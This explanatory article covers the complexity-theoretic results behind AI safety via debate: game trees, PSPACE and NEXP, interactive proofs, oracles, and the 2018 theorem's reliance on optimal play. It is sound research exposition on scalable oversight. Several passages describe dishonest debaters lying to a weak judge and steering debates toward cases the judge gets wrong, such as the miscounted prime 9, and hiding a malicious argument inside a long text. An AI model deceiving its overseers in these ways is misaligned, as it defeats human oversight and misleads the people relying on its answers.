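# What complexity-theoretic results on AI safety via debate assume about optimal play

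## The debate game, optimal play and complexity classes

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and supported it with a comparison to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

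Debate can solve every problem in PSPACE with a judge limited to fast computations, although PSPACE seems to include problems far too hard for such a judge to solve alone. A later variant adds cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent, and can solve every problem in NEXP, which is probably a larger class still. Both theorems assume that the debaters play optimally and can carry out any computation, however long, before they speak. No trained system meets that condition, so it is unclear how far the theorems apply to the systems people build.

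### The debate game

Debate is meant for tasks where ordinary human feedback is no longer enough. A system can learn some tasks, such as labelling photographs, by imitating a person. Other tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate but easy to recognise when done well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In still harder cases, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed. Irving and colleagues have the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim small enough for the human judge to settle.

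Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same, because nobody assigns either side a lie to defend. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and declares a winner. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater maximises its chance of winning. In the intended version, the judge is a person with an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

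Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate doesn't stop just because the judge feels certain. A judge who felt sure after hearing "Bali" had forgotten about the passport, and one who felt sure after hearing about the passport didn't know about the expedited service. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, so switching concedes the game. This rule is stricter than those of ordinary conversation, but it keeps debates short because they follow a single line of argument and never survey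 all the considerations.

During training, the systems debate each other many times, and a learning algorithm makes them more likely to repeat whatever won. After training, the user can ask a question and take the first answer without running a debate. The hope is that a system which has learned that false answers lose will start with a true one. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether it holds in a given setting as a question for experiment.

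### Trees, values and optimal play

A game tree represents every debate that could follow from a question. Each branching point is one debater's turn to speak, each branch is a statement that debater could make, and each endpoint is a finished debate with the judge's verdict. A single debate is one path from the top of the tree to an endpoint.

Backward induction determines who should win by working up the game tree from its endpoints. It marks each of the last branching points with the best result that the debater who moves there can get, then treats those marks as endpoints and repeats the procedure one level higher. The mark at the top of the tree is the value of the game. In optimal play, each debater makes moves that secure the best outcome they can guarantee against any opponent. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does. If the game is finite,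 the debaters take turns and see everything, the transcript fully determines the judge's verdict, and there are no draws, then exactly one debater has a winning strategy.

A simple example is a game with two moves. Alice chooses left or right, and then Bob chooses. After left, one of Bob's options ends in a win for Alice and the other in a win for Bob. After right, both of Bob's options end in a win for Alice. By backward induction, the left branch is a win for Bob, because he would pick his winning option, and the right branch is a win for Alice. Alice moves first and can choose right, so the value of the game is a win for Alice, regardless of who plays the two roles.

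Either player can still win a single game. If Alice blunders by going left and Bob replies correctly, Bob wins even though the game's value is a win for Alice. If Bob then blunders too, Alice wins, and the result matches the value even though both players erred. If Alice goes left with probability *a* and Bob then blunders with probability *b*, the result contradicts the value with probability *a*(1 − *b*). When *a* is 30% and Bob chooses at random, this happens in 15% of games. If Bob plays perfectly instead, it happens in 30%. Making only one player stronger can therefore make the result a less reliable indicator of the game's value.

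Irving and colleagues argue that short debates can settle large questions because a path chosen by strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree of points and counterpoints. That tree is the full reason for an answer, but it is too large for any judge to read. They compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur who could not evaluate a single professional move can watch one game between two professionals, count the score and form a sensible view of who is better. The inference from path to tree is sound to the extent that the players are good. A game between two beginners also ends with a score, but that score is very weak evidence about which opening move was best.

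The value of a tree also depends on the judge, because the judge's verdicts label the endpoints. If the judge rewards a popular falsehood, the debater who states it may have a winning strategy, in which case optimal play leads to the wrong answer. A debate's result can therefore be trusted only if the debaters play well enough for it to match the tree's value and the judge is accurate enough for that value to match the truth.

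Irving and colleagues frame most of their argument about training in terms of Nash equilibria instead of optimal play. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They prefer the term because some versions of the game have simultaneous turns, and because a debater of limited capacity may behave as though part of the game were hidden from it. The complexity theorem uses the simpler notion of optimal play and requires unbounded debaters, which can finish any computation before they move. It requires them because plain backward induction visits every endpoint of the game, and a debate of 100 statements with 30 options at each turn has about 10¹⁴⁸ endpoints.

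### Complexity classes

A decision problem is an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of the same form, such as "is this number prime?" for every whole number. Complexity theorists measure how the resources needed to answer grow with the length of the input, *n*. P, which includes primality testing, is the class of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

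NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, yet anyone who receives the right list can check it pair by pair. (The formal problem, Clique, lets the size of the group vary along with the network.)

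The polynomial hierarchy adds further turns. An NP problem is to decide whether there exists an *x* that passes a polynomial-time check. At the next level, the problem is to decide whether there exists an *x* such that the pair (*x*, *y*) passes the check for every *y*. One example is deciding whether there is a circuit *x* with at most *k* gates that agrees with a given circuit on every input *y*. This has the form of the two-move tree, where Alice chooses *x*, Bob looks for a *y* that defeats it, and a polynomial-time judge checks the pair. Each higher level adds one more alternation, and the number of alternations at any level stays fixed however long the input grows.

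PSPACE has no such limit. It contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player has a winning strategy in turn-limited Go on an *n*-by-*n* board. Backward induction needs little memory for this because it can explore one path at a time, record the best result so far, and reuse the memory for the next path. Going through all the paths may take exponential time.

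EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, roughly 2 raised to a polynomial in the input length *n*. One such problem is deciding whether a given program halts within *T* steps. A *T* written with *n* digits can be exponentially large, so running the program may take exponential time. NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P, in that its "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time, and these proofs may be exponentially long. An example of a NEXP problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to keep all neighbouring countries distinct on a map with far too many countries to write down, given only a short program that reports whether any two of them share a border. The proof would be the entire colouring.

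Each of these classes contains the ones before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ polynomial hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP

Theorists have proved few of these differences. They know that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP, because exponentially more time lets an algorithm of the same kind solve more problems. At least one of the steps from P to EXP must therefore be a real increase, but nobody has proved that any particular step in the chain is. Irving and colleagues use the symbol for strict inclusion when they place counting problems in PSPACE, but nobody has proved that this inclusion is strict.

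Whether P equals PSPACE remains open in December 2026, though AI systems settled many related questions during the year. A proof that they are equal would also show that P equals NP, a question Fortnow described as still unsettled on 3 December. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, but Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, as a proof that P differs from PSPACE would have to do. After the same result, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the chance that P differs from NP at 96%. If P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE, so P ≠ PSPACE deserves at least as much confidence.

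The PSPACE result shows that debate extends what a polynomial-time judge can decide only if P and PSPACE differ. If they were equal, the judge could answer every PSPACE question without the debaters. NEXP is likewise only conjectured to be larger than PSPACE. Both conjectures are very likely true, but the theorems on debate do not prove them.

### Growth with size, and fixed questions

These classes rank infinite families of questions, not individual ones. For example, whether the first player can force a win on the ordinary 19-by-19 Go board is a single question. One very short program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is correct, even if nobody can tell which, so formally the question takes almost no computation to answer. Go has a place in the chain only when the problem covers boards of every size.

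Results from 2026 show how far an algorithm's practical performance can differ from what its growth rate suggests. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard problem in NP of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as 2 raised to a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which drops below 2^(*cn*) for every *c*, but only once *n* is very large. At a million variables, with logarithms to base two and the unknown constant set to one, the exponent is still about 0.97*n*, compared with *n* for trying every assignment. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), concludes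 that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. Those solvers handle many real instances of problems that seem intractable in theory.

A theorem that guarantees a debate of polynomially many statements allows *n*² of them or *n*⁵⁰. It doesn't specify how long a debate about any single question will be, such as whether a particular program contains a back door.

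### Oracles

Nobody can write down a human judge as an algorithm, so the theory represents the judge with an oracle, which answers questions in one step. An algorithm with access to the oracle can query it at any point and use the answer without knowing how it was produced. In a model of debate, a query might be whether a person would accept a certain short inference, and the answer is that person's judgement.

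A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party is given access to the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. Many statements do not relativise. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls the classic example, in which some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ. An oracle that solves any PSPACE problem in one step makes them equal, because polynomial-time algorithms with this oracle can solve everything in PSPACE, and NP with the same oracle can solve nothing more. The two can differ when the oracle recognises at most one secret password of each length and the problem is to decide whether a password of length *n* exists. Anyone who has the password can prove that it exists with a single query, but an algorithm without it may have to try all 2ⁿ candidates, and the passwords can be chosen so that every polynomial-time algorithm fails.

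If a theorem about debate relativises, it still holds when human judgement replaces the oracle, whatever that judgement is. A theorem whose proof depends on the details of the judge's computation may not. The best-known theorem about a weak verifier questioning a powerful prover has a proof of this second kind. It states that the class of problems with such interactive proofs, IP, equals PSPACE, which includes every problem a quantum computer can solve efficiently. But Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reports a new oracle relative to which some problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently have no interactive proof.

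## 1981 to 1997: proofs judged by a limited verifier

The theorems about AI debate rest on results that complexity theorists proved between 1981 and 1997. In these results, a polynomial-time algorithm called the verifier has to decide whether a claim is true, with help from far more powerful provers that it has no reason to trust. In debate, the judge is the verifier and the debaters are the provers. Some of the older theorems protect the verifier against every possible prover. In others, as in debate, a false claim loses only if a second prover with the opposite interest plays well.

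### Alternation: computation as a game

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) studied machines that branch as they run. At an existential step, the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance. At a universal step, it accepts only if every branch does. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes such a machine as a game between two computationally unbounded players, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". They take turns for polynomially many rounds, then a verifier reads the transcript and names the winner. The game decides a problem if the "yes" player has a winning strategy whenever the answer is yes and the "no" player has one whenever it is no. Chandra and colleagues proved that these games can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

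Quantified Boolean formulas illustrate the connection. Such a formula puts "there exists" or "for every" in front of each of its true-or-false variables. One player picks values for the "there exists" variables to make the formula true, and a second player picks values for the "for every" variables to make it false. They choose in the order the variables appear. "For every *y* there exists a *z* that differs from *y*" is true, because the player who picks *z* has already seen *y* and can choose the opposite value. "There exists a *z* that differs from every *y*" is false, because the opponent sees *z* and can copy it. A formula is true exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. Deciding which formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any problem in PSPACE into a formula of this kind.

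Chandra and colleagues prove that games can decide everything in PSPACE by turning a long computation into a short game. Suppose a machine's complete state, including its memory, always fits into 1,000 bits. The machine then has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹. If it ever halts, it does so within that many steps, because a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever. The "yes" player claims that the machine gets from its starting state to an accepting state in this time, and names the state it reaches halfway. The "no" player disputes one of the two halves, and the "yes" player names the state at the midpoint of that half. After 1,000 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the verifier can check. In general, the number of rounds and the length of each message both grow in proportion to the memory, so the transcript's length grows with the square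 of the memory.

If the original claim is true, the "yes" player can beat any opponent by naming the real midpoint every time. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint the "yes" player names, and an opponent who can tell which half is false wins by disputing it every time.

A lying "yes" player can almost always beat an opponent who cannot tell which half of a claim is false. The liar names the state that the machine really reaches halfway, so the first half is true and only the second is false. If the opponent picks the first half, the remaining claim is true and the liar can defend it honestly to the end. The liar can do this in each of the 1,000 rounds, so an opponent who chooses by coin toss has to guess right every time, which has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

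Conversely, backward induction can determine the winner of any such game in polynomial memory, as it does for turn-limited Go, by exploring one line of play at a time. With *m* messages of *l* bits each, this takes roughly *ml* bits of memory, although there may be 2^(*ml*) lines of play to try. The same search finds the best moves, so the players can play optimally with polynomial memory and exponential time rather than unlimited power. The 2018 theorem about debate applies this result to AI systems.

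### One prover and random checks

In an interactive proof, the verifier tosses coins and questions a single prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability, and the verifier must reject a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has. Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) gives a simplified version of the proof.

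The proof begins by turning logic into arithmetic, a step known as arithmetisation. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The arithmetic expression agrees with the logical formula when the variables are 0 or 1. It also has values at other numbers, such as *x* = 5, where the logical formula has no meaning, and the protocol depends on these extra values.

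Suppose a dishonest prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for all four combinations of values, when it is true for only three. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the claim is that *x* + *y* − *xy* adds up to 4 over the four combinations. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the numbers from 0 to 100 occur. The verifier asks the prover to add up the expression for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and send the result as a polynomial in *x*. The correct answer is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, and the verifier would notice the mismatch. The prover therefore has to send a false polynomial, such as 2*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.

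The verifier now picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 11 there and the correct one gives 6, so the prover has to defend a new false claim, that 5 + *y* − 5*y* adds up to 11 over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. To do this, it has to send another false polynomial, such as *y* + 5 instead of 5 − 4*y*. The verifier picks *y* = 7, where the prover's polynomial gives 12. It then computes *x* + *y* − *xy* itself at (5, 7) and gets −23, which is 78 modulo 101. Since this is not 12, it rejects the claim.

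Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round at most one of the 101 random numbers can turn the prover's lie into a true statement. Over two rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 2/101, or about 2%. The bound is *dm*/*N* for a polynomial with *m* variables, degree *d* in each, and random numbers from a set of size *N*. Babai, Fortnow and Lund explain in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that a prover who cheats once will probably have to keep cheating on polynomials with fewer and fewer variables, until the verifier can check the remaining value directly.

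In a quantified formula, "for every *x*" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there exists an *x*" combines them in the same way as "or". Each of these operations can double the degree in the remaining variables, so a formula with many quantifiers could produce a polynomial too long for the verifier to read. Because 0 and 1 equal all their positive powers, the protocol can replace *x*⁵ with *x* without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, and it adds rounds to check these replacements. For a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses of three terms each, Katz shows that no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above (3*mn* + *n*²)/*q*, where *q* is the prime used as the modulus. With 100 variables, 400 clauses and a prime near 2⁶⁴, this bound is about 7 in a quadrillion.

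Optimal play matters here too, but only as the worst case. To show that PSPACE contains every problem with an interactive proof, Katz calculates the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. The calculation works by backward induction, taking the maximum wherever the prover moves and the average wherever the verifier tosses coins. A less capable liar can't exceed this maximum, so the guarantee holds for weak provers as well as strong ones. In the midpoint game, by contrast, a liar is more likely to win against a weaker opponent. True claims need a capable advocate in both settings. An honest prover who can't compute the right polynomials will fail to convince the verifier, so a rejection is good evidence that a claim is false only if the prover could have proved it had it been true.

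The one-prover theorem also shows that a game can keep its power when coin tosses replace one of the players. Feigenbaum describes Papadimitriou's "games against nature", in which the "no" player moves at random, and the closely related Arthur–Merlin games, which require a clear gap between the chances of accepting true and false claims. Both decide exactly PSPACE. In the midpoint game, a random opponent almost never exposes the liar, because the liar can confine the error to one half of the computation, where a random challenge may miss it. But a random question is very likely to expose a lie about a low-degree polynomial, because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point.

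### Two provers who cannot communicate

A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP may have only exponentially long proofs, such as a complete colouring of a map with exponentially many countries. The verifier can't read a proof that long, and a single prover could make up the colours as the questions arrived. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers, who can agree on any plan in advance but can't communicate while the verifier questions them. Babai and colleagues proved that MIP, the class of problems with such proofs, equals NEXP, and that two provers are enough.

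A second prover makes it risky for the first to change its answers depending on what the verifier has already asked. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover. Because the second prover hears only that question, its possible answers form a fixed table with one entry for each question. If the first prover departs from this table on even one of *t* questions, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/*t*. After *tn* repetitions, the chance that the verifier has missed the departure every time is below *e*⁻ⁿ.

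A fixed table can still be wrong. A colouring might fail at a single border among exponentially many, and a verifier that checked borders at random would almost never find it. In *Lecture 26*, Apon explains how the protocol solves this problem. The verifier treats the question as an exponentially long logical formula, and a short program can produce any clause of it on request. The proof assigns true or false to every variable. Honest provers extend this table of 0s and 1s to a much larger range of numbers, using a function that is linear in each of its inputs. The verifier tests for this property by asking for values at random points along random lines. It then runs a version of the one-prover protocol on a single sum, which is zero only if the proof satisfies every clause. At the end, it asks the provers for the few values it needs from the extended table.

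The test can't rule out a table that differs from a proper one in a small fraction of places. Babai and colleagues show that such errors raise the provers' chance of escaping detection in the sum protocol by at most this fraction. Their definition of soundness requires that any set of provers, even one that has planned a deception together, have a chance of less than 2⁻ⁿ of succeeding with a false claim. No prover has to be honest or look for mistakes in another's answers. The verifier needs only coin tosses and a guarantee that the provers can't communicate.

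NEXP is known to be larger than P, so this result gave the first efficient proof systems for problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. However, Babai and colleagues could not rule out that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could solve them without provers.

### Rivals with private messages and debates read in part

Theorists also studied games in which the players don't see everything. In a refereed game, the verifier exchanges messages with each player separately and decides what to pass on. A player may then need to choose moves at random, as in poker, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. According to Feigenbaum, a 1997 paper by Feige and Kilian showed that one-round refereed games decide exactly PSPACE and those with polynomially many rounds decide exactly EXP. Both results assume that the verifier must distinguish true from false claims by a clear margin and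 that the players remember everything they have seen.

If the "yes" player forgets earlier questions and answers but the opponent remembers everything, the games decide exactly NEXP. A player who can't remember earlier answers can't adapt later ones to fit them, so it behaves much like a fixed table of answers. Cross-examination later let debate decide NEXP in a similar way.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Approximation Algorithms for PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) studied debates that the verifier only spot-checks. The players see everything and write their moves in a code that makes an error affect many parts of the transcript. With a number of coin tosses proportional to log *n*, the verifier can then decide any problem in PSPACE after reading a constant number of bits. Drucker later made these debates much shorter in *Efficient Probabilistically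 Checkable Debates*. If a circuit of size *s* can define the ordinary debate, the coded version needs only slightly more than *s* bits.

If the claim is true, the "yes" player can win a spot-checked debate every time. If it is false, the "no" player can win with probability at least two-thirds, but only by making the right moves. Spot-checking therefore lets the verifier read much less, but the verifier still depends just as much on a capable "no" player. Another version replaces the "no" player with coin tosses and still decides all of PSPACE. Unlike the first, it protects the verifier against every possible "yes" player.

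### Why AI safety researchers still use rivals

When a protocol doesn't consult an oracle, a single prover looks like a better design than debate, because it handles the same problems and the verifier doesn't have to rely on a capable opponent. But AI safety researchers want people to make the final judgement, and a protocol can consult a person only as an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a system that drafts laws or contracts, where correctness depends on how people read the text. They point out that IP = PSPACE is false in general when computations can consult an oracle.

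The one-prover protocol fails at its last step if part of the formula depends on a human judgement, such as whether a person would accept a certain passage. At that step, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at a point like (5, 7). A person can judge a passage stored as a string of 0s and 1s, but a string with a 5 and a 7 in place of two of its bits doesn't encode a passage, so the verifier has no human judgement to use.

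A cleverer protocol can't always avoid the problem. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, credit Fortnow and Sipser with showing in 1988 that, for some oracles, PSPACE contains problems without any interactive proof. An oracle that recognises at most one secret password of each length shows why. Suppose that no password of length *n* exists and that an honest prover can convince the verifier of this. If one password is then added at random, a dishonest prover can give the same answers as before, and the verifier will notice nothing unless it tries the new password. If it makes 1,000 queries and passwords are 100 bits long, the probability that it does so is less than 10⁻²⁷. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with almost the same probability as it accepted the true one. Adding more provers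 doesn't help if they all want the claim accepted.

A rival solves the problem by naming the password, which the verifier can confirm with one query. Russell and Sundaram state more generally that, for every oracle, ordinary debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with the same oracle, as long as the queries count towards the memory limit. The proof by midpoints still works because it doesn't depend on what happens within a step of the computation. If the disputed step is a query, the verifier queries the oracle and compares the answers.

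Such failures are typical. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP and PSPACE differ for almost all oracles, meaning with probability 1 if a coin toss fixes each of the oracle's answers. Russell and Sundaram show that debates against a coin-tossing opponent are only as powerful as one-prover proofs, whatever the oracle. A random opponent can therefore no longer replace a strategic one with almost any oracle. Spot-checked debates also lose power, because with almost any oracle, a verifier that can read only *n*ᵏ bits of the debate for some fixed *k* can't decide some problems even in NP. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Feige and Kilian's protocols for refereed games rely on algebra that does not relativise, so competition between provers isn't enough by itself either.

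A result about almost all oracles doesn't rule out a one-prover protocol that exploits some regularity in how people judge, because human judgement is not a random oracle. *Affine Relativization* (Aydınlıoğlu and Bach, 2017) identifies one regularity that would be enough. PSPACE problems still have interactive proofs if the oracle also answers questions at the extra numerical points, in a way that fits a low-degree polynomial. It is hard to see how a person could answer this way. The obstacle also disappears if the judge is a program whose code is available, because the protocol can then turn the program into arithmetic. In 2026, researchers published single-prover proofs for certain computations that consult an oracle.

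Irving, in a June 2025 post on why results about debate need to relativise, compared what a polynomial-time verifier needs in order to reach each class:

| Class | If the proof need not relativise | If the proof must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, possibly malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers, possibly colluding, who cannot communicate | Two competing provers with oracle access to each other |
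| RE | Two provers, possibly colluding, who share entangled qubits | Two competing provers with pointers into a store of unlimited size |

RE contains the problems for which some program with unlimited time and memory eventually confirms every "yes" answer. Irving includes it mostly as a curiosity, since no real computer has unlimited storage. Oracle access in the NEXP row means that the debaters can question each other, and the verifier can question them, without revealing what came before.

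Irving notes that using competing provers for NEXP requires assuming that they play a zero-sum game optimally, which is a much stronger assumption than using colluding provers requires. In the password example, a rival with no other source of information would have to try up to 2ⁿ strings to find the one that refutes the claim.

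## 2018: debate with a polynomial-time judge solves PSPACE

Irving and colleagues connected the older work on games with the training of AI systems. Their Theorem 1 states that for every problem *L* in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, solves *L*. The proof takes two sentences, because complexity theorists had already shown how to turn any PSPACE problem into a game of alternating moves. That earlier work supplies a judge *H* and a number of moves *n* such that the answer to a question *q* is "yes" exactly when

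∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁) = 1

Here ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Alice argues for "yes" and chooses *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, while Bob argues for "no" and chooses the other statements. The judge outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins.

### What the theorem assumes

The designer chooses the judge after choosing the problem, and the same judge must work for every question in that problem. A judge for turn-limited Go checks the rules and counts the score, while a judge for a problem about prime numbers needs arithmetic. Nobody can design a human supervisor to suit a problem in this way. Using a person as the judge therefore assumes that human judgement already suits the problem, whereas the theorem lets the designer choose a judge that does.

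That property is a rule under which the side with the correct answer has a winning strategy. A judge who always declares Alice the winner is fast but lacks such a rule, because the value of every debate is then "yes", whatever the question. The formula above builds the right rule into *H*, and *H* never misapplies it. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, describing the judges in their theory as "limited but free of error".

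Both the number of statements and the length of each must be polynomial in the length of the question. The theorem still holds if the judge of a 100-statement debate can follow only three consecutive statements at a time, although Irving and colleagues suspect that people would make more mistakes under that restriction. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, later showed that a judge who tosses no coins can decide any PSPACE problem after reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is now the length of the question. One debater writes out every step of the judge's computation, and the other points to a wrong step.

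A real debate allows a fixed number of statements, and some questions need more. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who shows that a question needs more. If the question is who wins a certain game, Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle it and then play to delay the end. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he refutes her claim of ignorance; otherwise, it stands.

Irving and colleagues left the debaters' computing power unlimited so that the judge's feedback would be the only thing that could hold them back.

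"Solves" means that the value of the game equals the right answer for every question in the problem, with no chance of error. This applies to the tree of possible debates, so the verdict in a debate between two particular systems can still be wrong. The formula also assigns the sides, so one debater always has to defend a falsehood, unlike in the game proposed for training.

### Who has to play well

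Only the debater with the correct answer has to play optimally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this condition formally in their 2026 paper: the honest debater must be able to force the correct outcome against any strategy the dishonest debater uses.

Every move available to the losing side counts as optimal play, because backward induction marks them all as losses. An optimal liar may therefore tell a crude lie or a subtle one. The choice matters only against an opponent who might miss the subtle lie. The theorem excludes such opponents, so it can't be used to predict which lies trained debaters will tell.

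The same condition splits into two guarantees. Completeness means that Alice can win with any true claim, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that Bob can defeat any false claim, whatever Alice does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines both against an arbitrary opponent for its own protocol, as the 2018 theorem does implicitly. Completeness depends on Alice's skill and soundness on Bob's. Since nobody knows the answer beforehand, in practice both must be able to play perfectly whenever the truth is on their side.

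A winning strategy also works against a stronger opponent, so the theorem doesn't require the debaters to be equally capable. For real systems, however, Irving and colleagues rely on roughly equal strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. They suggest using the same neural network for both sides.

In their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restated the guarantees of a debate protocol in terms of rewards. The debater with the correct answer always has a strategy that earns a higher expected reward than the opponent. They regard this as a justification for training by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself. However, the reward helps only if training finds that strategy.

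### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Testing one number is fast, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to *n* bits. The fastest counting method they cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps. For 200-bit numbers this is about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a machine performing a billion billion steps per second. A debate about the same count takes about 200 rounds.

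With a limit of 20, for example, there are eight primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but Alice claims that there are nine. She has to say how many of the nine are in each half of the range, and Bob disputes one of the two counts. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

| Range | Alice's claim | Alice's division | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
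| 1–20 | 9 | 4 in 1–10, 5 in 11–20 | 4 and 4 | 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 2 in 11–15, 3 in 16–20 | 2 and 2 | 16–20 |
| 16–20 | 3 | 2 in 16–18, 1 in 19–20 | 1 and 1 | 16–18 |
| 16–18 | 2 | 1 in 16–17, 1 at 18 | 1 and 0 | 18 |

The judge tests 18, finds that it is not prime, and declares Bob the winner. Before that, the judge only checks that each pair of counts adds up to the claim Alice is defending. If her counts don't add up, she loses immediately. If they do, at least one must be false, because the true counts add up to a different total. Bob can therefore always keep the debate on a false claim.

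If Alice had claimed eight, she could have given the true count for every range. Bob could not have won, because any half he disputed would have led to a number that Alice had classified correctly. So her optimal play is to tell the truth from the start.

The result changes if the judge makes even one mistake. Suppose the judge thinks 9 is prime and is right about every other number up to 20. Alice can now claim that there are nine primes, counting 9 as one of them. Whichever of her claims Bob disputes, the judge will agree with her at the end, so she wins. If she truthfully claims eight, Bob can steer the debate to 9 and win. The judge's mistake has changed the value of the game, so two perfect debaters will now reliably produce the wrong answer.

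Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE result that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice. They leave open whether people are above this threshold. If people are not, they suggest taking a majority vote among several judges or training people to judge better. Theorem 1 shows only that a judge who never errs is good enough. A judge with high average accuracy may not be, as the mistake about 9 shows, because debaters can steer towards the cases the judge gets wrong.

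### Why supervision need not be the limit

The positive case for debate starts with a comparison of training methods. In the theoretical model, a system that learns by imitating the judge's own answers can learn to solve only problems in P. If it searches for answers and the judge checks them, it can reach NP. Adding an opponent who challenges the answer raises this by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and allowing polynomially many turns raises it to PSPACE. Irving and colleagues match the first two stages to supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. The judge is equally weak throughout and gives only one bit of feedback on each question or debate, but the opponent makes that bit more informative.

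The holiday question is a small example of this gain. Suppose there are 1,000 possible destinations and the judge can correctly compare any two. Finding the best one by direct search takes 999 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and the judge makes one comparison. If Alice doesn't name the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win, so with perfect play she names the best.

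In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described how debate can similarly reduce the judge's reading for long pieces of work. Two debaters each write a book of a few hundred pages on the same subject, and one hides a malicious argument in the middle. The other only has to point to that passage, and the judge can reject the book without reading all of it. An author who expects this has a reason to write a good book.

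Irving and colleagues conclude that, at least in theory, model capacity and people's ability to train models may limit what a system can learn, rather than supervision. They hoped debate would make systems safe without making them weaker. Developers would be less likely to use safe training if it produced weaker systems.

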